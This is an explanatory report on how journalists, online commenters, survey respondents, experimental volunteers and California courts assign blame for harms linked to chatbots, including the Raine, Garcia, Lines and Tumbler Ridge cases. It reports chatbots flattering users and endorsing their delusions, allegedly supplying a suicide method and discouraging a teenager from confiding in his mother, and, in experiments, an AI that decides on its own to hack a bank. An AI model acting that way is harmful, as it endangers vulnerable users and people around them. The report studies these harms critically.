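Au Yeung and colleagues write that pressure on developers and regulators is arguably the greatest benefit of recognising the problem, even without a formal diagnosis. They think recognition could also help patients, because doctors might ask about chatbots when someone first becomes psychotic, as they already ask about drugs. Patients might also find it easier to convince doctors and insurers that their problem is real.

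It is hard to tell how much pressure the label itself has created. OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, before most of the press coverage of delusions, and its later changes followed lawsuits as well as headlines. In December 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents US state attorneys general, described "sycophantic and delusional" AI as a danger to the public in a letter to leading AI companies. The letter was forceful even though it applied the word "delusional" to the product instead of the user.

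Nielsen and Osler doubt that the label "AI psychosis" puts lasting pressure on companies. After public criticism, OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable, but users complained that it was cold, and within weeks the company made it friendlier again. They take this as a sign that companies can ignore even an alarming label when agreeable chatbots bring in revenue. That may be too pessimistic, since a chatbot can be friendly without endorsing delusions, and in scripted tests GPT-5 confirmed delusions much less than GPT-4o did. But a label meant to press companies would work better if it named the fault in the product instead of the user's state.

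### What reporting guidelines advise

Suicide-prevention groups have long advised journalists against attributing a suicide to a single cause. *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), from the British helpline charity Samaritans, warns against speculating about the "trigger", because most suicides have no single trigger. The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention give similar advice. These groups are cautious because coverage can contribute to deaths. Samaritans cites research that linked media reports of celebrity suicides to a 13% rise in suicides over the next month or two.

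This advice applies to all three explanations. A reporter who attributes a death only to depression ignores it as much as one who attributes the death only to ChatGPT. The advice doesn't protect companies from blame, because a company can be responsible for one cause among several. The phrase "contributed to", which journalists used in 14 of the 61 articles, is compatible with both the guidelines and serious criticism of OpenAI.

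Deciding how much to say about the person who died is difficult. Miers wants journalists to ask why people missed earlier warning signs, but she objects when they make victims look ill. A reporter who mentions that Adam Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years gives a fuller account, but repeats part of OpenAI's defence and may lead readers to see him only as a patient. Leaving this out makes ChatGPT look like the only cause. Samaritans suggest discussing wider risk factors, such as mental health problems, alcohol and deprivation. A reporter can do this without diagnosing anyone, though it helps readers less in judging a particular lawsuit.

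Chat logs create a more direct conflict between guidance on reporting suicide and the public's need for evidence. Samaritans advise against publishing the content of suicide notes or similar messages, since vulnerable readers may identify with the person who died. A teenager's last messages to ChatGPT can closely resemble a suicide note. But the public could not judge what the chatbot did without the logs, which were journalists' main source in more than half of the 61 articles. Reporters could reduce the risk by paraphrasing the chatbot's replies and leaving out the person's farewell and any method. Only 18 of the 71 articles followed the simpler advice to include a helpline or another source of help.

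Guidelines on reporting suicide seem to improve coverage a little. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after guidelines came out. Stories that avoided blaming a suicide on a single cause became 16% more common, so if 50 in 100 had done so before, about 58 would afterwards. The true increase could plausibly be as small as 2% or as large as 33%. Other changes in journalism may account for some of it. Only three of the studies looked at the number of suicides, too few to show whether the guidelines saved lives.

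Samaritans also consider it safer for news outlets not to open stories about suicide to comments, partly because readers speculate there about the cause.

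## How online commenters and survey respondents assign blame

When a newspaper closes its comment section, readers can still speculate on Reddit, a website of discussion forums organized by subject. Researchers have studied what people write there about teenagers and companion chatbots. Others have used surveys and experiments to ask people whom they hold responsible when an AI system is involved in a harm.

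### Replies to teenagers on Reddit

*Who is Responsible for Teens' AI Companion Overreliance?* (Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues, 2026) analyses replies about safeguards and responsibility on a forum for Character.AI users. The replies were to posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17 and said they relied too much on the chatbots. Commenters who explicitly discussed responsibility often assigned it to parents and platform companies, not to the teenagers. They described parents as gatekeepers and criticised design choices that might put minors at risk. They also debated whether restrictions would undermine teenagers' independence and deprive them of something they valued.

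This qualitative study describes the arguments people made, not what share of commenters made them. Many replies may not have mentioned responsibility. A companion paper, *You Need to Drop the App* (Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues, 2026), examined 973 comment threads under 144 posts of the same kind. Most replies offered advice or emotional support, though some were dismissive or mocking. Teenagers who described withdrawal or excessive use tended to get practical strategies, while those who had relapsed more often got reassurance. Telling a teenager to delete an app treats them as able to change their behaviour, but it doesn't blame them for the problem.

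These commenters were writing to a teenager who had asked for help, and nobody had died. People may judge a stranger in a news story more harshly. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* quotes the research team's earlier conclusion that "designers now carry the responsibility" for building systems that protect teenagers. That view doesn't make the team's analysis wrong, but the result would be more convincing if researchers with a different view also reached it.

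Calling chatbot use an addiction also affects who gets blamed. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) compared teenagers' posts with six signs of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse. According to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), users who worried about their time on Character.AI themselves called it an "addiction" and felt it was outside their control. Someone who accepts that description will probably blame the user less, but could blame either a compulsive illness or a product that encourages compulsive use.

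Parents on Reddit tend to blame the product. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), they say children become attached to chatbots because the apps are always available and always agreeable. One parent described the apps as "built to hold their attention through constant validation". Parents have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, just as young users have a reason to prefer one that blames parents, but both explanations could be right.

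The three main explanations leave out the users who create many of Character.AI's characters. Commenters in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* variously held the company, these creators and the people chatting responsible for how a character behaved. Some creators accepted responsibility and took a character offline to rework it, or warned people that a new one might behave unexpectedly. But the platform gave them little insight into how their instructions affected a character's replies, so it would be unfair to blame them as much as the company that built the underlying system.

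### Ridicule and defence of adults

There seems to be much less research on how commenters treat adults who become delusional or fall in love with a chatbot. Some commenters mocked even teenagers who had asked for help, so adults are probably mocked too, but the Reddit studies can't show how often.

Some writers defend such users. Nielsen and Osler point out that a user can hold odd beliefs or have an intense romance with a chatbot and still share everyone else's reality. In her Techdirt article, Miers recalls that communities once condemned suicide as a moral wrong, refused burial rites and sometimes buried the dead at crossroads. She considers the phrase "committed suicide" a relic of that time.

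Miers's history helps explain why blaming mental illness appeals to people who want to be kind. Treating suicide as a health problem replaced a much harsher form of blaming the person. But Miers also objects to commentators who make chatbot users look ill. Calling a user ill may protect him from blame but also give people another reason not to take him seriously, especially if he is not ill.

### What potential jurors think

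Reddit commenters are not typical of the public. DOAR (2026), an American litigation consultancy, surveyed 1,010 jury-eligible people from all 50 states. About two thirds would hold chatbot owners responsible when the products "play a role in a suicide". More than three quarters supported safeguards such as giving out helpline details, passing worrying conversations to human reviewers or preventing chatbots from discussing suicide methods.

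The quoted phrase comes from DOAR's press release, which summarises the survey question without printing it. If the survey used similar wording, respondents had to assume that the chatbot had contributed to the death, which OpenAI denies in the Raine case. The word "responsibility" is also ambiguous. DOAR's headline refers to support for "liability", but a respondent could think a company is morally responsible without thinking it should pay damages. A respondent could also hold both the company and the parents responsible.

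People may also judge a general question differently from a particular case. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) cites research showing that people judge distant wrongs more severely because they apply moral principles and pay less attention to circumstances. A juror who learned about a user's long illness might therefore be more lenient towards the company than a survey respondent. But jurors also read the chats, which could make them angrier.

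According to DOAR, older respondents were more likely to hold companies responsible, and those more familiar with AI were less likely to. The press release gives no percentages for either difference. The two findings may overlap, since older Americans tend to use AI less.

A national survey from June 2026 is consistent with this age pattern when only respondents who chose "hurt" or "help" are counted. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports that Americans are more likely to think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. For depression, 41% of adults under 30 chose "hurt", compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. But the older group was also more often unsure (46%, compared with 20%) and less often chose "help" (8%, compared with 23%). Among those who chose either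 "hurt" or "help", 80% of the older group and 64% of the younger group chose "hurt". This share was also higher in the older group for loneliness (74%, compared with 68%) and stress (68%, compared with 52%).

The two surveys are compatible because older people are less likely to have an opinion about chatbots, but those who have one are more negative. However, Pew did not ask about blame, and someone can think a product does harm without thinking its maker did wrong.

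DOAR sells research on jurors to legal teams, so it has a commercial reason to present jurors' attitudes as important and hard to predict, though no obvious reason to favour either side. Its findings are reasonable evidence that many potential jurors are open to blaming a chatbot company, but poor evidence of how they would decide a case in which the company disputed what caused the harm.

### Experiments with a bank theft

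Carro and Lagnado ran five studies with British and American volunteers, changing one fact in a story to measure how blame changed. In most versions, an AI system hacks accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. The volunteers rated each party from 0 to 100 for cause and blame. They also judged how well each party could have foreseen the result and how likely the theft would have been without that party.

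In the first study, 50 volunteers judged a scenario in which Henry tells an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself to rob a bank. Their average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for Henry. Of their written explanations, 26% referred to intention or foresight, 20% to the AI's autonomy and 18% to breaking a rule.

The second study repeated this story with new volunteers and added two new versions. In one, Henry ordered the AI to hack the bank, and volunteers blamed him far more than the AI (87 versus 47). In the other, the AI developed an ambition to gain power and chose both the goal and the method. Its average blame was 73, almost the same as when it chose only the method. Volunteers blamed the AI much more when it chose to steal, but its having ambitions of its own made no measurable difference.

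Later studies reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking, or added the company that developed the AI. The table shows average blame from the second, third and fourth studies. About 50 to 80 people judged each version.

| Story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in story |
| The same, but the developer did too little safety testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |
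| Henry orders the AI to hack | 87 | 47 | Not in story |
| The same, but the developer ignored what its tests revealed | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The AI asks for money and Henry decides to hack | 94 | 26 | Not in story |
| The AI orders Henry to hack | 87 | 57 | Not in story |

The volunteers blamed the developer heavily in both versions that mentioned one. Mentioning the developer reduced Henry's blame from 50 to 36 when his goal was harmless, but not when he ordered the theft. The AI's blame did not change significantly in either case. The volunteers apparently thought they could blame the developer and still blame the AI. This is relevant to news coverage, where journalists put the chatbot's behaviour first more often than the company's decisions.

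Volunteers blamed Henry less in the version with the developer, which is surprising because that version also gave them a new reason to criticise him. He went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to keep watching it. The company's failure seems to have mattered more to the volunteers than his.

The fall was only just statistically significant, and it comes from comparing separate groups of volunteers recruited for different studies. The groups' average ages were 38 and 46. If older people are more inclined to blame companies, as DOAR found, age could explain part of the difference.

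The fifth study suggests another explanation, that people may blame a user less whenever a story includes more parties. It had no developer, but described the AI as two parts: a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When Henry had a harmless goal, his blame fell from 50 to 28, a larger drop than in the study with the developer. Carro and Lagnado did not include a version in which the developer had tested its product properly, which researchers would need to separate this explanation from a reaction to corporate carelessness.

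### Blame and control

Carro and Lagnado interpret their results with the culpable control model, which the psychologist Mark Alicke proposed in 2000. According to this model, people judge how much personal control someone had over a harm by considering whether he acted freely and on purpose, how directly his action produced the result, and whether he wanted or expected that result. Someone who knocks over a vase during a seizure affects it directly, but he can't control his movements and doesn't want to break it, so few people would blame him.

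The model fits the versions without a developer well. When Henry orders the theft, he acts freely and wants the result, while the AI seems only to carry out his instruction. The volunteers blame him more, even though the AI takes the money. When he asks only for money, he neither wants nor expects a theft, and the AI looks like the one in control. When the AI instead orders Henry to hack the bank, he could refuse, so the volunteers still blame him more than the AI.

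It is harder to explain why people blamed the developer so much, since the developer did not want the theft and was further removed from it than the AI was. Carro and Lagnado suggest that mentioning a developer makes the AI seem less free, because someone else shaped its behaviour. But if that were so, the AI's blame should have fallen clearly, and it did not. A simpler explanation is that people expect a company to know and test its product. In the version where Henry ordered the theft, volunteers gave the developer 81 for foreseeability and Henry only 71, even though he had the theft in mind from the start. Carro and Lagnado did not ask directly about control, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

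If the model also applies to chatbot harms, it predicts that people will blame a user less when illness reduces his control. Michael Lines believed that he might have a divine calling and did not expect to end up in hospital. Adam Raine knew what he was planning, so his share of the blame would depend on how freely people think he acted. The model does not predict where the rest of the blame goes. People might blame the company instead, particularly if it knew about the illness, or decide that the illness was the cause and nobody was to blame.

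The versions with reversed roles most closely resemble the lawsuits in one respect, since a person takes the final action after reading what an AI wrote. The volunteers blamed that person much more than the AI, which seems to help OpenAI. But Henry robs strangers, while Adam Raine and Michael Lines were themselves harmed, and few people would judge a suicidal boy as they would a thief. The reversed versions also gave volunteers no developer to blame.

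### Human-like wording

If blame depends on who seems to be in control, describing an AI as if it had a mind could make people blame it more. Banks mentions research in which people who saw a mind in an AI treated an ordinary malfunction as deserving moral blame. According to Carro and Lagnado, the same research found that people then held the human involved less accountable.

It is less clear that wording alone produces this effect. The earlier experiment with the fictional Dr. A.I. found at most a small shift in responsibility. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger test with 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models (the systems behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend products and videos. Half of these texts used human-like wording, such as "think" in a ​statement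 that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the others referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible for harms in short scenarios. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Hou and colleagues used a statistical method that can distinguish evidence of little or no effect from a lack of evidence. When they combined the results for the two kinds of technology, they found evidence that human-like wording made little or no difference to how people ranked any of the three parties. For language models alone, the evidence was clear only for the developer and inconclusive for the user and the AI.

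Another group read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. Alarming coverage may therefore change people's opinions of AI without changing whom they hold responsible for a particular harm.

The test could have missed some effects. Participants had to rank the three parties without ties, so someone who came to blame both the AI and its developer more could not express this. The human-like wording also appeared in general articles about the technology, not in the description of the harm. And people who read every week for years about chatbots that "admit" or "decide" things may respond differently from people who read a few articles in one session. Even so, Carro and Lagnado produced much larger shifts by changing what Henry,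 the AI and the developer had done. A newspaper probably affects readers' judgements more by leaving out a company's failure to test its product than by using human-like verbs for a chatbot.

### From a bank theft to a mental health crisis

Carro and Lagnado's experiments were about a bank theft, so they cannot show how people judge a user who is ill. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) tested a closer case. They asked 298 people to read about a patient who harms herself a few hours after using a service her clinician recommended. Some read about an AI therapist called BeBetter, and others about Ben, who works for a helpline. Depending on the version, the therapist was warm and helpful, followed a script, or was uncaring.

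Participants blamed BeBetter about as much as Ben, but they judged the people behind each service differently. When Ben was uncaring, they blamed him much more than the clinician or the helpline head who trained the staff. When BeBetter was uncaring, they blamed it, its developer and the clinician to a similar degree. One participant wrote that BeBetter was only a computer program and "cannot carry ANY culpability", but on average participants did blame it. This fits the bank experiments, in which people blamed the developer heavily but still blamed the AI.

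Qiao and colleagues did not ask how much the patient was to blame because they considered the subject too sensitive, but some participants mentioned her responsibility anyway in their written explanations. They did so in 24% of responses when the therapist was warm, 10% when it followed a script and 4% when it was uncaring. So people turned to the patient's own actions mostly when they could find little fault with her care. OpenAI's emphasis on how often ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help could have the same effect, making the product look caring and drawing attention to his own actions.

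Neither research team varied the user's diagnosis. A useful experiment would describe a man who enters hospital with delusions after weeks of talking to a chatbot. A third of participants would read that he had no history of mental illness, a third that he had bipolar disorder but hadn't told the chatbot, and a third that he had bipolar disorder and had told it. Within each group, half would read that the chatbot endorsed his delusions, and half that it questioned them and suggested seeing a doctor. The story would otherwise be identical, and the man would survive so that it was less distressing to read.

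Participants would then rate the man, his family, the chatbot and the company separately for cause and blame, and state whether the company should pay damages. They would rate the illness only for cause, since an illness can't be to blame. If people think illness makes other causes unimportant, they should rate the chatbot lower for cause whenever the man has bipolar disorder, even if it endorsed his delusions. If they accept the argument of Lines's lawyers, they should blame the company most when the man had disclosed his diagnosis and the chatbot endorsed his delusions anyway. People could do both, rating the chatbot lower for cause but blaming the company more.

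Such a study would need to be fairly large. Carro and Lagnado aimed for about 64 people in each group, enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of around 15 points on their scale. Detecting a difference half that size takes roughly four times as many people, or about 1,500 across the six versions. Researchers could then ask some participants to discuss the story in groups of twelve and rate everyone again, since jurors have to reach a decision together.

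## How courts divide responsibility

California jurors who find a chatbot company liable must divide the fault into percentages that add up to 100, whereas volunteers in Carro and Lagnado's bank experiments could give a user and an AI 80 points each for the same theft. In a product liability case, jurors must first find that the chatbot's design or warnings were defective and that the defect helped cause the harm. A judge may end the claim earlier by ruling that a chatbot isn't legally a product, or that the user's own act was a superseding cause.

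As of early December 2026, no jury seems to have decided such a case about a chatbot. Judges have mostly ruled on whether lawsuits can go ahead, and at that stage they assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and lawyers have traditionally regarded software as a service. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), Character.AI relied on this view when Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued it in a Florida federal court. Judge Anne Conway disagreed on 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

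Conway separated the app from the conversations people have on it. She treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", in a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, while a character's opinion about death is probably an idea expressed within it. Sycophancy is harder to classify. GPT-4o's suggestion that Michael Lines might have a divine calling was an idea, but his lawyers blame it on a design that made the chatbot agree with people.

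According to Rinkerman, Conway also held that Garcia had alleged enough to show that the defendants owed a duty of care, and let her sue Google as the maker of a component of the app and for allegedly helping Character.AI do wrong. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that Conway let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech that the First Amendment protects.

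No appeal court is likely to review this reasoning. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the companies appeal early, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Rinkerman quotes a report from a parallel case in Colorado, in which the two sides told the court on 6 January that they had an agreement in principle. The settlement with Garcia means no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Judges elsewhere can borrow from Conway's decision but don't have to follow it.

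National Law Review contrasts two 2023 rulings in which California judges disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. A state judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge declined to classify whole platforms and considered each disputed function separately. If a judge examined ChatGPT function by function, its memory or age checks might count as products even if its replies did not. That would be a problem for plaintiffs who argue that memory, warmth and flattery caused harm in combination.

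OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. If the courts agree that it is a service rather than a product, the families will lose their strict liability claims. They can still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The next ruling on this will most likely come from San Francisco, where one judge is handling the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, created the group with 12 cases. Seven sets of plaintiffs had asked the court to coordinate eight of them, including the Raines', and Judge Stephen Murphy added the other four. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, under Judge Ethan Schulman.

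OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The order doesn't give their reasons, but the Raines had sued more than two months before the seven plaintiffs who sought coordination, and they may have feared delay. Murphy paused all 12 lawsuits until a coordinating judge took over, and barred further argument until then about whether the complaints were legally adequate.

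Coordination saves work because lawyers can question the same OpenAI employees once instead of dozens of times. The plaintiffs who requested it expected to question at least 20 company witnesses and 15 experts for the original eight cases alone. The claims remain separate, though. A finding that GPT-4o was defective might help every family whose relative used it, but each family would still have to prove what the defect did to their own relative.

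Four of the original lawsuits also rely on a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide. Plaintiffs can sometimes use a violation of a criminal statute as evidence of negligence, and Conway allowed a similar argument under a Florida law on child exploitation. The California statute may not fit these cases well, because plaintiffs would have to show that someone acted deliberately, and nobody at OpenAI wrote the replies.

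### Defective designs and missing warnings

The Raines rely partly on one of California's two tests for a defective design, which is based on what an ordinary customer would expect. In a 1994 case about a car, the California Supreme Court limited this test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. Most people know a parked car shouldn't catch fire, but they may be less sure what a chatbot should do when a boy who has mentioned suicide says he is writing a story.

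The other test compares a design's risks and benefits. It helps families because once they have shown that the design helped cause the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. That burden makes sense for OpenAI, which holds most of the records of how it tested GPT-4o.

Chatbots are unusually difficult to assess under either test. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why such systems produce one word rather than another. Nobody can trace a sentence that encouraged a delusion to its source in the system the way an engineer can trace a car's failure to a bolt.

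Families may not need to show how GPT-4o produced a particular reply, because jurors can compare whole models. Jurors could find GPT-4o's design defective if OpenAI could have released a version that challenged delusions and kept most of what users valued. The scripted tests described earlier offer evidence for such a comparison, though the safer models in them came out after Adam Raine's death.

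A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that it knew of, or that scientific knowledge at the time would have revealed, if ordinary users would not have recognised it. The plaintiff must also show that the missing warning made a difference. Focal News quotes Mathias Habib's father as saying that if his son had known of a risk, he "wouldn't have touched it". Jurors might doubt that, because teenagers often ignore warnings. They might more readily believe that a warning would have changed his parents' behaviour, since his father says they were not worried about ChatGPT at all.

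### How illness affects the question of cause

California juries decide causation by asking whether the defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause or even the largest one, but it doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. So the jury still has to consider whether Adam Raine would have died anyway, which nobody can know for certain. His family only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

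Joe Simpson, one of two fellow psychiatrists Frances (2026) interviewed for *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, expects companies to argue first that a user's heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. He compares this to the long debate over whether cannabis causes psychosis or people who are becoming psychotic use more cannabis. Because there is little research on chatbots, he thinks experts for each side will have to argue about causation case by case.

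This defence is serious, and the clinical evidence can't rule it out. An expert witness would have to rely on one person's chats, the timing of their symptoms and what relatives had seen.

If the family gets past this point, the victim's illness helps its case, because a defendant must pay for the full injury even if a healthier person would have been hurt less. Under California's standard jury instructions, however, people who were already unwell can recover damages only for the worsening of their condition, not for the condition itself.

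Suppose a man with bipolar disorder was already becoming manic and would have spent two weeks in hospital anyway. After a chatbot endorses his delusions, he spends three months there and loses his job. If the jury accepts that the chatbot caused the additional harm, the company owes him damages for the extra ten or eleven weeks and the lost job, but not for the first two weeks. It can't reduce those damages by arguing that most people would have dismissed the same replies.

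Jurors need fairly detailed medical evidence to make a division like that. A death may be impossible to divide, because the person either would have died at about that time anyway or would not have. A history of illness could still lower the damages if it suggests the person would have earned less or died younger. It may also help the family prove negligence if the company knew of the illness, as Lines's lawyers say OpenAI did.

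### Arguments about a plaintiff's home life

Social media companies have faced juries sooner than chatbot companies, and their trials give some idea of what families can expect. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a plaintiff who said that Meta and Google had designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. According to Joe Pierre, whom Frances also interviewed, the jurors concluded that the companies knew of the dangers and failed to warn people.

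Thousands of similar lawsuits are waiting, so the court is holding bellwether trials, a few test cases whose results help both sides judge what the others are worth. In August a lawyer for the next two plaintiffs asked to combine their trials. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that Meta's lawyer called them "fundamentally different cases". Each side had a tactical reason for its position, because jurors are likely to think about the app if they hear two teenagers describe it, and to learn more about a teenager's life if they hear from only one.

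In September, social media companies and the teenagers suing them disagreed about whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. The companies have a fair argument for including it, because violence at home can cause depression and anxiety, and jurors who never hear about it might blame an app for harm a parent caused.

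There is also a good argument for excluding some of the evidence of violence. California judges can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, and jurors who dislike a father may refuse his daughter money even if they think the app harmed her. Evidence of violence could also help either side. A frightened child may spend more time online and be easier to harm, and the rule that defendants must take victims as they find them would then protect her.

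The same disputes will probably be sharper in chatbot trials. OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit already cites Adam's complaints that people around him ignored his distress. Unlike most evidence about family life, those complaints come from the chats themselves, so the Raines can hardly ask jurors to read ChatGPT's replies without the messages that prompted them. A judge could still tell jurors to treat the messages as evidence of what Adam told ChatGPT, not as proof of how his family behaved.

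### Whether a suicide breaks the chain

Even if a defective chatbot contributed to a suicide, a court may treat the person's decision to die as a superseding cause. Under the leading California case, the 1960 appeal court decision *Tate v. Canonica*, a careless defendant is not liable if the person understood what suicide meant and could have stopped himself. The defendant may be liable if his carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable suicidal impulse. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable even without such an impulse, if the distress was a substantial factor in the death.

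This rule could hurt the Raines, because Adam planned his death and discussed it with ChatGPT over many weeks. OpenAI's lawyers can argue that this shows he was in control of his actions. The family's lawyers can answer that planning and compulsion often go together in a suicidal illness, and that he was 16. The court in *Tate* also required the illness to result from the defendant's wrong, which is a problem for the family if he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The Raines would do better to argue that ChatGPT turned thoughts he had lived with for years into an impulse he couldn't resist.

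The rule gives families a reason to exaggerate how little control the person had, and companies a reason to exaggerate how calm and determined he was. Most people in a suicidal crisis are probably somewhere between the two. The rule also dates from a time when psychiatrists knew less about suicide, and it isn't clear how far judges will apply it to strict product liability, which doesn't depend on whether the company was careless.

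Courts take a different approach when the defendant's job was to keep the person safe. In 1968 the California Supreme Court let a family sue a hospital after a suicidal patient died by going through an open window. The hospital could not reasonably call his suicide unexpected, because preventing it was part of its job. Twenty years later, the same court refused to hold a church liable for the suicide of a young man whom its pastors had counselled. It ruled that people who are not therapists have no general duty to send a suicidal person to professional help.

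OpenAI will want to compare ChatGPT to the pastors, who offered conversation but took nobody into their care. The comparison is a fairly good defense against the claim that the company should have called someone. It is a weaker defense against the claim that ChatGPT supplied a method or discouraged Adam from talking to his mother, because the pastors' case was about a failure to act. Pierre mentions a 2017 Massachusetts case in which a judge convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for encouraging a friend's suicide, even though the friend had made the decision to die. That was a criminal case in another state, and she knew whom she was writing to, but it shows that a court can treat words as a cause of a suicide.

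### When the user attacks other people

The estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, are suing OpenAI separately. First County Bank's case on behalf of Adams's estate is in the San Francisco group. Emily Lyons is suing in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's estate. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause her case because the bank's was already under way.

On 13 April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to make the federal case against OpenAI wait for the state case. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In the five-page ruling, described in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he decided only this question and expressed no view on whether ChatGPT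 caused either death.

His reason may affect how courts later divide responsibility. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as saying that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's suicide. A jury might find that replies portraying Adams as a spy led to her killing, but that too little evidence connects them to her son's death. Another jury might find the opposite.

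In cases about shootings, OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida in September 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

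The first half of that argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its systems flagged it for violent content. Employees discussed telling the police but decided that the messages did not show an immediate enough risk. In April, families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco accusing the company of negligence and of supplying a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026).

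OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss these cases too. A judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT records with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), and a fuller version of OpenAI's motion became public on 7 December. According to a Chinese news report on the motion, IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's special duty to warn. It also accuses the families of quoting selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

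Those figures are decent evidence that ChatGPT did not simply go along with her. They have little bearing on the decision by OpenAI's employees not to call the police. They may even hurt the company, like the count of referrals in Adam Raine's case.

The therapists' duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1970s case in which a patient told his doctors he intended to kill a young woman and later did. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect any identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. Lior (2026) reports in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that 29 states impose such a duty, 17 only permit therapists to warn, and four have no such rule.

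Lior wants courts to consider a narrow version of this duty for AI companies. Judges would ask what the company knew and whether it responded reasonably. Because the claim would be for negligence, they would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or find a defect in it. Lior thinks the duty might extend to users who are a danger to themselves, and cites a lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas. He alleges that Google flagged his son's account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it before Jonathan died by suicide.

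There are good objections, several of which Lior raises herself. Even trained therapists predict violence badly. Many users write about violence without meaning any, so companies would report a lot of innocent people, and often nobody could identify the intended victim. A company might also monitor less to know less. Lior expects judges to reject such deliberate ignorance, but they may find it hard to recognize, since a company can always say it reduced monitoring to protect its users' privacy.

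The duty would fit Tumbler Ridge better than most cases, because people at OpenAI had reviewed the account and considered what to do. But the shooter does not seem to have named her victims to ChatGPT, and *Tarasoff* concerned a threat to a particular woman. If the families win this argument, the court will extend the duty both to a new kind of defendant and to victims nobody could have identified in advance.

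### How California would divide the damages

California uses comparative fault, so an injured person who was partly to blame can still recover damages, reduced by their share of the blame. This applies to strict product liability as well as negligence, and if the person died, their share reduces what the family receives. Jurors compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, so they would compare Adam Raine with a reasonably careful 16-year-old rather than an adult.

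Under a ballot measure that Californians passed in 1986, what a company owes depends on the type of loss. It can be made to pay other wrongdoers' shares of economic losses, such as lost earnings and medical bills, but only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain or a family's loss of someone's love and company.

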